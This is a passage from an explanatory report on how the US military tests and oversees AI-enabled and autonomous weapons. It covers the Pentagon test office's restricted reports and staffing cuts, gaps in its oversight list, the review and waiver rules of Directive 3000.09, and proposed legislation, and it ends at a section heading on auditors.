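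The number of reports didn't rise either. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for 2024 counts 47 reports, including 29 system evaluations. A year later, the totals were 43 and 28. Approvals of individual test plans rose from 65 to 87, so more results may be coming. On this evidence, guidance on testing AI has grown since the start of 2024, but published findings about particular AI systems have not visibly increased.

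Some of this is to be expected, because operational testing comes late in a programme and several of the most likely candidates hadn't reached it. But the MQ-25 entry shows that the office can explain in print why there are no results, and readers would learn a good deal from a similar paragraph on each programme that contains a trained model.

### Public and restricted editions

Access to the reports has narrowed more than once. The Pentagon temporarily withdrew them from public view after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but still gave journalists paper copies, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*.

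In December 2021 the trade press reported that the office would again restrict what it published about weapons programmes. This time it produced a more specific edition for officials and lawmakers, marked as controlled unclassified information, and a less detailed one for the public. Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon’s Decision To Limit Details In Public Report* describes a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, to reverse the decision, arguing that it could hinder efforts to fix weapons that were unsafe or didn't work. Congress's 2022 amendment requires an uncontrolled edition as well but sets no minimum level of detail for it, so an edition with little detail could satisfy the requirement.

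The largest restriction came on 30 July 2026, when the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Readers now need a Common Access Card, the department's identity card for staff and some contractors. In a statement quoted by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives an official's more specific reason, that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports.

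That worry has some basis. Facts that are harmless one at a time can be revealing together, and a language model can compare 25 editions in minutes, where an analyst might have needed weeks. The F-35 and Aegis entries would give it material to compare. But the worry is a weak reason to remove old reports, because foreign governments have had up to 25 years to download them. POGO found that the files still opened on 17 August for anyone who had the direct address, and it has posted its own copies. The argument is stronger for future editions, whose contents no adversary has yet seen.

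Requiring a card to read the reports may also be unlawful. On 12 August 2026 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth to demand that the department restore the reports and keep releasing them (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They relied on the clause that requires the Director to submit an unclassified, uncontrolled version to Congress. That clause doesn't mention a website, but POGO cites a second statute that requires the Pentagon to post the reports it owes Congress on a public one. Together the two provisions make a strong case against the card requirement. The legislators asked for answers by 26 August, and at the end of that month Defense News reported that the office still required a card.

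The oversight list has also become harder to consult. In early July 2026, DOT&E's *Publications* page had a public list dated 14 May and a version for cardholders that the office updated every week. By mid-August, POGO found, the page linked only to a list that required a card. People outside the department now have to rely on old copies to check whether the office oversees a particular AI programme, and they can't easily tell whether a newer list exists because the office issues these lists at irregular intervals.

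## Which military AI systems fall outside the test office's oversight?

The test office oversees only systems on the oversight list, and none of the criteria for the list mentions AI. For a listed programme, the office must approve the test strategy and the operational test plans before testing starts, and it sends its own report to Congress. For any other programme, the military service that wants the system plans the tests, runs them and judges the results. The list shrank by about a third in 2025, while the Pentagon was increasingly using fast purchasing routes that don't automatically put a system on the list.

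### How a programme gets onto the list

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that also defines the four judgements, sets the criteria for the oversight list. The list includes every major defence acquisition programme, meaning a purchase above cost thresholds set by Congress. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* describes overseeing these programmes' operational tests as the office's statutory duty. The Director may add other programmes that could grow past the thresholds, attract strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, provide a critical combat capability, or make a "militarily significant change to an existing system".

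Cost is a poor guide to how much can go wrong with an AI-enabled system. A target recognition model may cost little compared with the aircraft that carries it. A drone that picks its own targets may be cheap enough for the services to buy in batches that stay below the threshold. The Director's other criteria are broad enough to cover both, but someone has to tell the office they exist. The instruction requires the services to send the office a programme's acquisition strategy, if there is one. Retraining the model in a drone already in service may not require a new strategy, so the office may not learn of the change.

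The office notifies the officials in charge of classified programmes directly, so a system that is missing from the unclassified list may still have independent oversight of its tests. The instruction requires the Director to "publish" the unclassified list, which is hard to reconcile with the new access-card requirement.

### The faster routes

None of the Pentagon's six acquisition routes exempts a weapon from operational testing. The instruction requires a test strategy on each. The routes differ in how much testing comes before fielding and in whether the law requires the test office to take part. The MQ-25 tanker follows the traditional route for major programmes, where the Navy can't go beyond low-rate production until the office has reported.

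The "middle tier" is a shortened route for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, and it falls outside the office's formal mandate. If a middle-tier system is on the office's oversight list, the office must approve its test strategy before the system formally enters the route. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts were on the list in February 2026. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in the 2024 financial year specifically to oversee more of them. The gap would matter less if those 15 were the largest or riskiest, but the count doesn't show whether they are, or how many of the other 95 or so use AI.

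Staff at the test office told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests, though they were not describing a known case. In an earlier review, published in December 2025, GAO had recommended that Pentagon policies require programmes to involve testers from the start. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Eight months later, two legislators wrote that the Pentagon had not acted on any of the 13.

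Programmes on the software route must deliver something useful within a year of receiving money, and new capabilities at least once a year after that. The Air Force's cloud-based command software, which has quarterly releases, fits this pattern. The service's test agency decides how thoroughly to conduct a release's operational test, based on how critical the release is to the mission. The test office has to approve that decision only for listed programmes. The agency's testers are supposed to monitor the developers' own tests, but only "as resources allow". An unlisted decision aid with monthly updates could therefore get very little operational testing if the agency is short of people. The route doesn't rule out independent oversight, though, since the Air Force software has an entry in each of the test office's last two annual reports.

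The urgent route, for equipment that troops need within two years, allows part of the evaluation to take place after deployment. Troops may then be the first to find out how a model behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

The Pentagon also buys commercial AI, including language models, by subscription. If it buys a subscription as a service, the instruction requires operational testing only where the service will help provide capabilities that affect how well troops can fight. The test strategy then focuses on resistance to cyberattack and whether the service works with other systems. A tester could follow that strategy fully without measuring how often the model gives a wrong answer. The Pentagon's separate test procedures for AI exclude generative AI, so they don't require this measurement for language models either.

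Experiments are harder to classify. The best-known current example involves the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a semi-autonomous drone meant to fly with crewed fighters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, as of February 2026 the service planned to let airmen experiment with the drones that summer, as it prepared to choose between competing designs. By early April, its experimental unit had flown several sorties to refine the procedures for operating and supplying the drones under threat, according to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme*.

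A unit can learn a lot from such flights. The instruction encourages testers to use data from exercises, but it still requires a dedicated operational test to answer any remaining questions. The MQ-25 is an example of the problems that can arise when a service tries to rely on flights that nobody planned as an operational test. The test office's 2025 annual report has no entry on Collaborative Combat Aircraft, but the drones could still be on the oversight list, because many listed systems have no entry.

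### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to eliminate any function that was redundant or not required by law. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), left the office with 30 civilian posts, at most one for a senior executive, and 15 military staff. The memo also ended all contractor support within seven days and put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, in charge.

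Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. The pay of fewer than 100 civil servants could account for only a small part of that, so most of the savings had to come from contracts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* put the number of contract staff between 100 and 200.

Accounts of the staffing cut start from four different figures. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives 126 and 106, both from GAO's review. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94, from a defence official. The rows of a staffing table that GAO published with its review add up to 89.

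| Starting figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 126 | Civilian posts the office was authorised to fill |
| 106 | Those of the 126 posts that somebody held at the time |
| 94 | People on the staff: 82 civilians and 12 military |
| 89 | Authorised civilian posts in the front office and the five units in GAO's table |

Nobody has explained publicly why the official counted 82 civilians and GAO counted 106. GAO's table has no row for the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the reorganisation abolished, and this may explain the gap between 89 and 126. Depending on the starting figure, the order cut civilian staffing by 63 to 76 per cent.

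By January 2026 the office was authorised to have 45 civilians. (The memo's total was also 45, but that included 15 military staff.) Staffing recovered unevenly, according to GAO's table. The air, naval and land warfare units together had 48 posts before the memo, 14 in June 2025 and 19 in January 2026. The space and cyber units went from 24 to 8, then to 18. Most drones, unmanned boats and ground robots would come under air, naval or land warfare, where staffing recovered least. The directorate for emerging technologies is also gone, so the office probably lost more of its capacity to oversee AI than the overall figures suggest.

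### Which programmes came off the list

GAO reported 237 programmes on the test office's oversight list in 2021, 266 in 2023, 265 in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Other totals for 2025 differ because the list changed during the summer. On 5 August, the Pentagon told Senator Warren that the list had 251 programmes. Two days later, the office posted a much shorter version online. An October letter from Warren and Representative Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) put the number of removals at 94 in one passage and 99 in others. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) counted 152 remaining programmes, which is consistent with 99 removals from 251. The office reported 173 at the end of September. The public version leaves out classified programmes, which might explain some of the difference.

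The new list was dated 31 July, before the Pentagon's reply. Warren and Norcross suspected that the reply was deliberately inaccurate. Whoever drafted it may simply have used the previous list, and the letter contains no evidence that would settle which explanation is right.

The fall of 92 programmes overstates how much oversight was lost, because many removals were routine. DOT&E said it had reviewed each programme against its criteria, merged some entries, and kept some programmes under live-fire oversight while dropping operational oversight. GAO found that some programmes were removed because they had been cancelled or their tests were complete. The office dropped the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a bomb designed to destroy deeply buried targets, after the Air Force had used it successfully against Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing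 Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*.

Other removals are harder to justify. The office stopped overseeing operational tests of the XM7, the Army's new rifle, and of the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to replace some Black Hawk helicopters. The legislators wrote that the Army was trying to speed up that programme before testing was complete. They also named several missile-warning programmes that could become part of Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defence system. None of the programmes they named is mainly an AI system, but the chemical detector with the new algorithms came off the list during the same review.

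By a rough calculation, the shorter list seems to have made up for only part of the lost staff. Before the cuts, the office had fewer than three programmes per post, based on GAO's count of 89 posts and the Pentagon's count of 251 programmes. The cut to 30 posts raised that to more than eight, and with 45 posts and 173 programmes it is now just under four. The real workload is heavier because these figures leave out the loss of the contractors, and GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more than they could handle. The calculation doesn't prove that the office chose the removals to fit its staffing, which the two legislators have asked about twice.

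### Undocumented shortfalls

GAO concluded in June 2026 that the office had become less able to oversee even the 173 programmes that remained. Its action officers, who each follow particular programmes, said they had taken on more work, work outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one area where the office lacked knowledge. For about two months the officers could not access the central store of raw test data, because the work of the contractor that runs it, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had stopped. They also had less space that was secure enough for classified work.

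GAO's main warning was therefore that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in any of the qualities the four judgements cover. Troops can often work around a weakness they know about, but if no evaluation has recorded it, commanders can't plan for it and Congress can't ask about it. Suppose the Army's test plan for the invented recognition model leaves out snow. A test office with enough staff could refuse to approve the plan. Without that check, the problem might go unrecorded until a unit in the Arctic reports it.

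The warning relies heavily on interviews with action officers, who have an interest in the size of their office, though the staffing figures and the interruption in access to data aren't matters of opinion. Military Times pointed out that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a fielded weapon with a fault that the office had missed. That isn't very reassuring, because the review ended only about a year after the cuts, and it is hard for an auditor to find a fault that nobody has written down.

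GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data, but it made no formal recommendations. Congress had already required the Secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its job. It had also asked for a report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of passing the 2026 appropriations act, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026.

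In August 2026 Warren and Norcross wrote again, in the letter that also demanded the return of the annual reports (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Among their 26 questions, they asked for the analysis behind the $300 million estimate and whether the services or defence companies had helped decide which programmes came off the list. The Pentagon had told Warren a year earlier that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had been involved in the internal review. According to the letter, the Pentagon had still not supplied any analysis to justify the cuts.

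### The case for a smaller office

Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon said the change would return the office to the role Congress intended and show greater trust in the services. Some former officials support parts of this case. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary who had earlier run Pentagon acquisition, said the office's scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". He called the office burdensome but valuable. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, strongly opposed the cuts but acknowledged that it performed many functions that no law spelled out.

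In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, a former senior defence official said a smaller test office was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services carry out the tests and write the first evaluations. The official said a change in testing standards would be a more serious concern, but that the memo didn't involve one.

William LaPlante, who ran acquisition under President Biden, answered that the services' testers may lack the influence to get faults fixed. He thought the services test thoroughly partly because the office would otherwise report the gaps to Congress. He also expected the need for outside experts to grow as weapons used more AI.

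The former official's argument is reasonable for a rifle or a truck, which the services have tested for generations, but weaker for AI, where the methods are new and the services have less experience. The argument also concerns safety more than disclosure. The Navy's own testers found the F/A-18's range problem, but the Pentagon's summary for Congress left it out. Even if the services test an unlisted AI system well, the public may never see an independent account of the results.

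The standards could also change. In its 2025 annual report, the test office promised to "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy, guidance and manuals in support of Hegseth's acquisition reforms. As of April 2026, DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the Pentagon's training university for acquisition staff, listed no newer version of the operational testing instruction. The test office wanted to reduce or even remove the separation between company, developmental and operational testing. Combining tests saves time and can reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix, but it also makes it harder to separate a developer's own results from independent evidence. Hegseth has been open about the trade-off, telling an audience in November 2025 that he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

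### New bodies for unmanned systems

The Pentagon is also changing who buys autonomous systems. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. A portfolio manager supervises purchases rather than independently judging whether the systems work, though the headline uses the phrase "new oversight".

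On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets an initial operating date of 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The memo also sets deadlines for nominating a commander, creating robotics careers and consulting Congress about powers to buy equipment. As Vincent reports them, neither the mission nor the deadlines include independent testing.

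The existing instruction on operational testing already requires combatant commands to fund, carry out and report on such tests through a designated test agency. The new command could follow the precedent of US Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment and has a small submarine in the test office's latest annual report. But cheap drones bought quickly and in separate batches are the systems least likely to reach the cost threshold, so their place on the oversight list would depend on the Director's choice and on a staff that has shrunk.

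The memo sets 31 December 2026 as the deadline for discussing the command's purchasing powers with Congress. Legislators could use those talks to make the test office's oversight a condition of the new powers. Their leverage may be limited, because the memo says the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

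## What do the rules on autonomous weapons require to be tested and reported?

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out the testing that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through, whatever they cost and however the services buy them. It also names the officials who must approve some of them. Ash Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version in November 2012, and the current one took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive is public, but the Pentagon says very little about which weapons it has approved, refused or exempted under it.

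### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets once activated counts as autonomous, even if an operator supervises it and can stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else itself, including finding possible targets, ranking them and timing the shot.

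The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, or any system that isn't a weapon. The same software, such as the invented Army model that recognises vehicles, can therefore be subject to very different rules depending on its use.

| Use of the model | Directive's testing rules | Senior review |
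|---|---|---|
| Labels vehicles in video from an unarmed drone | Don't apply | Not required |
| Guides a missile to a tank that the operator chose | Apply | Not required |
| Lets a supervised gun shoot down drones attacking a staffed base | Apply | Not required |
| Lets an armed drone find and hit any tank in an area | Apply | Required twice |

The boundary between the second and fourth rows can be unclear. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a swarm of drones sent against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for them one at a time, they may be selecting their own targets, and the directive doesn't specify how much of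 this searching they can do before the weapon counts as autonomous.

Whether a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the review depends on intention as well as engineering: it is exempt if its users don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. But in 2023 its chief executive said the operator still made the final decision on each target, according to Just Security. A new operating procedure could make a drone like that an autonomous weapon without any change to its hardware. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change without approval, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if a commander did so.

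*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies a larger gap. Software can now combine sensor feeds, assign targets and direct many drones at once, but people still read the directive as a rule about the drones. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets. Under the current text, a programme office could argue that its targeting software is not a weapon system and so is exempt from the directive's testing rules.

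### No "human in the loop" requirement

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for an operator who chooses or approves each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgement here means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to search a defined area for an hour could satisfy the requirement. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said no single level of judgement suited every situation.

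In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's text doesn't support that, because it sets up a procedure for approving weapons that work without an operator's approval of each target. The official may have meant that the Pentagon keeps an operator involved in practice, but the public can't check whether it does.

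The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon either. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters this before its release and called the new text "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### The testing it demands

The directive requires developmental and operational testing for every weapon it covers, "regardless of the acquisition pathway" and whether or not the weapon is on the test office's oversight list. Engineers must also verify and validate the hardware and software, which means checking that they meet the specification and do what users need. The testing must include a search for behaviour that nobody designed or expected.

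For weapons with AI, testers must also establish that the AI is robust according to its own design requirements and that developers can quickly reprogram it with new data. The reprogramming requirement is meant to let a programme correct bad behaviour soon after troops discover it.

Testing continues after the first operational test. Programmes must collect data as the test office directs and check that changes haven't weakened critical safety features. The test office can order extra tests for each new "operating state". A drone might have separate states for searching, tracking and attacking. If an update lets it go straight from searching to attacking, the office can have the whole system tested again. This is one of the better parts of the directive for AI because it directly addresses weapons that change after testing.

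However, the directive sets no numerical standard for passing. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected and that failures are rare and limited in effect. A programme could claim sufficient confidence after 299 trials without a failure or after ten. The Department of Defense's research and engineering chief is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive doesn't contain any. One number for every weapon would be a poor fit, because a jammer that fails does less harm than a missile that hits the wrong vehicle, but each class of weapon could have its own threshold.

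It is also unclear who would notice if a service tested too little. If a semi-autonomous missile isn't on the oversight list and needs no senior review, the service that wants it can be the only body that judges the test results. The directive doesn't require anyone to report those results to Congress or the public.

### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third approval comes from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

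The first review mostly covers design and plans. The officials must verify that commanders can exercise judgement over the use of force, and that the weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that a test plan exists and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

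Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must see evidence that testers have assessed its performance and reliability in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and have shown that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must have suitable training and an interface they can understand. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could cause failures. A full legal review must also be complete, which some allied governments require for their own weapons.

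A file that met all these requirements would contain much of what a useful test report needs, including results with an operator and the test conditions. But the directive doesn't require even a short public notice that a review has taken place.

The directive exempts many weapons from review by these officials, including semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or mass attacks, if they target equipment and not people. The other exemptions cover supervised autonomous weapons that target equipment to defend unmanned vehicles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers.

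The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. A base's defensive weapon no longer has to be at the base it protects, so its supervisor may be elsewhere and may lose contact with it. The revision also added an exemption for defending unmanned vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". A robot carrying supplies through enemy territory could have an autonomous gun to defend itself without senior approval, as long as the gun targeted equipment. That equipment could include enemy tanks, which usually have people inside.

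Some work can also go ahead before each review. For major programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin full engineering work, so laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments come before the first review. The second review is required before "fielding", which means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A unit could therefore experiment with an armed autonomous prototype before the second review. Some experimentation at this stage is sensible because the reviewers need test results, but it becomes a problem if it gradually turns into routine use.

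An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers them. The directive doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a substantial change to an algorithm. A working group with members from the test office, the CDAO and other parts of the Pentagon can advise whether a weapon needs a review, but it relies on the service to ask.

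The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the officials who conduct the reviews may request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. The waiver clause doesn't cover the separate section on testing, so the service would still have to test the weapon, but the three officials would no longer have to verify that it had.

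### Has any weapon been reviewed or waived?

The clearest public answer is from 2019, when the Pentagon told Breaking Defense in a statement that the directive had not yet required it to put any weapon through the senior review. So either no weapon had met the conditions for a review, or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for any that did.

The Pentagon later became less forthcoming. Its press release for the 2023 revision, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, described the department as "a transparent global leader in establishing responsible policies". On 30 January 2023, days after the revision took effect, officials briefed groups linked to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham, the campaign's founding coordinator, said the officials would not comment on specific weapons when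 asked how the department had used the review. The press release's description may be fair for the policy, whose text is public, but the department did not disclose how it applied the policy.

The change from "none" to "no comment" might mean that a weapon had entered the review by 2023, or it might equally mean that the press office had become more cautious. No public information shows which. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials still hadn't publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, published that June, called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive. In July, Just Security knew of no reports that the military had fielded an offensive fully autonomous weapon, and of no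 direct Pentagon statement that it hadn't.

No official appears to have said publicly whether the Deputy Secretary has ever granted a waiver. The 2019 statement doesn't rule one out.

### What Congress added

Congress has imposed three reporting duties in successive annual defence acts. Each requires the Secretary of Defense to inform the congressional defence committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

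| Subject | When | What the committees must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the directive (section 251, 2024 act) | Within 30 days | A description of the change and the reasons for it |
| Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons (section 1066, 2025 act) | Every year until the end of 2029 | A "comprehensive report", which since the 2026 act must also cover legal reviews |
| Waivers (section 1061, 2026 act) | Within 30 days of the waiver | The rationale, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last |

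The committees should learn from the annual report which weapons the department has approved and deployed, information that officials won't give the press. The Congressional Research Service mentions no public version of the report. The law requiring the Pentagon to post online the reports it sends to Congress, which POGO cited in the dispute over the test office's reports, might also apply to this one.

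The waiver rule is more explicit about secrecy. Under the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, each notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. This gives the public a better chance of seeing the notices, but the rule doesn't require publication. Congress excluded controlled unclassified information from the public edition of the test office's annual report, but it didn't do so for these notices. An official could describe the weapon in general terms, put the details in the annex and mark the notice itself as controlled.

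The notice doesn't have to describe the weapon's tests or their results. Troops may also have already used the weapon by the time the committees learn of the waiver, since the need was urgent and the Secretary has 30 days to notify them. Still, the committees should now be able to distinguish between the two possible meanings of the 2019 statement, at least for new weapons.

None of these duties clearly covers a decision that a weapon doesn't need a review. The directive calls for Pentagon purchasing rules that make programmes document these decisions before development and again before fielding, so a record should exist inside the department. But if officials classify a borderline weapon as semi-autonomous, there is no waiver to report, and a report on approved autonomous weapons might leave it out.

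### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before.

The memorandum's policy section calls for agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It doesn't direct the Pentagon to test less, and a drafter could use it to justify either a shorter review or a stricter one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable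 for the use of AI.

The White House also ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, for review before publication "where appropriate". This could lead to more public guidance on how to test, which is already the best-documented part of the subject. The White House also promised a classified annex to the memorandum within 90 days, so some of the instructions on sensitive issues will be secret. Neither clause requires anyone to publish test results.

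The deadline worried Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked what would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He argued that a hurried update could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. An ally might then restrict American use of its bases, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a poorly tested weapon.

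Gallego's six questions covered safeguards against friendly fire, enemy manipulation and harm to civilians in host countries. He also asked whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys such systems, had staff working on civilian harm. He didn't ask for test results or ask whether any weapon had received a review or a waiver. He wanted answers by 26 June. He had received none when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

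Horowitz was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the military would put reliability first in the weapons it fields, and that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology. He did think it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. His point about reliability is reasonable for faults that endanger a weapon's own users, since commanders have strong reason to want those fixed. It is less reassuring about rare errors that harm other people, which take far more trials to find.

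No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without releasing it. If it has issued one, the defence committees should have received a description of the changes within 30 days. In any new text, the most important clause to check will be the one that applies the testing rules to every covered weapon, regardless of how the services buy it. A revision could weaken that clause and still keep the senior review.

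Meanwhile, the effort to field autonomous weapons has continued. Vincent reported that the Pentagon plans to send the President its choice for the first permanent head of the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027.

### Proposals to put the rules into law

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a Secretary could no longer change those rules without Congress. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 4697, on 8 June 2026. It would keep the two senior reviews and most of the exemptions, but it has no waiver for urgent military need. It would also require a review for some defensive weapons that are now exempt, if they would operate over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

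Most of its testing clauses repeat the directive's, with a few additions. Tests would have to include a realistic civilian presence, cyber testing would take place every quarter, and guidance on testing would have to include red-teaming. Tests "may" also examine whether operators have enough time to think and can reject the machine's recommendations. These checks are among the most informative, but a programme could skip them because they are optional.

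The test office would gain the most work. It would have to approve operational and live-fire test plans for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those outside its oversight list. That would extend its approval to cheap drones that are not on the list, but the office would struggle to review all these plans with its reduced staff. It would also keep a central repository of incidents, weapon failures and unintended behaviour, which investigators could use to see whether the same fault had occurred in two services' weapons.

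The bill's reporting clauses go well beyond existing law. Twice a year, the Secretary would send Congress a report on how AI had performed in significant operations, including failure modes, critical incidents and any civilian casualties. In a second twice-yearly report, the Secretary would list every fielded system that couldn't be certified as complying with the act, explain why it was still in service, and give a plan to fix or retire it. The bill would also require a one-time review of weapons already in use, after which the Secretary would have to stop using any that failed the act's main requirements. The bill isn't entirely consistent here, because it also lets the Secretary justify continuing to use such a weapon while it is being fixed.

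All these reports would go to the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees. Schiff's bill would require the Pentagon to publish only its AI ethics principles, its responsible-AI strategy and any revisions to them. Even if the bill passed unchanged, the public would have no new right to see test results or entries in the repository. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

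The Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar framework in its draft of the 2027 defence act, which it finished on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the language to a different bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft would write the existing reviews into law, set criteria for testing and create a repository that includes near misses. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

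The House committee's version, approved five days earlier, mostly directs the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves it more discretion than the Senate's. Liang considered the Senate language's prospects uncertain. That language would make the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon had asked Congress that year to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

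## What have auditors and inspectors general found?

GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general can examine an AI-enabled system whether or not it is on the test office's oversight list, so they could report on the cheap drones, decision aids and software subscriptions that the test office may never see. Since 2024 they have published a fair amount about military AI, but most of it covers late policies, vacant posts and unfinished plans, and almost none of it reports how often a particular system was wrong. The reviews most likely to contain that information are classified.

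### How auditors get access and what they can publish

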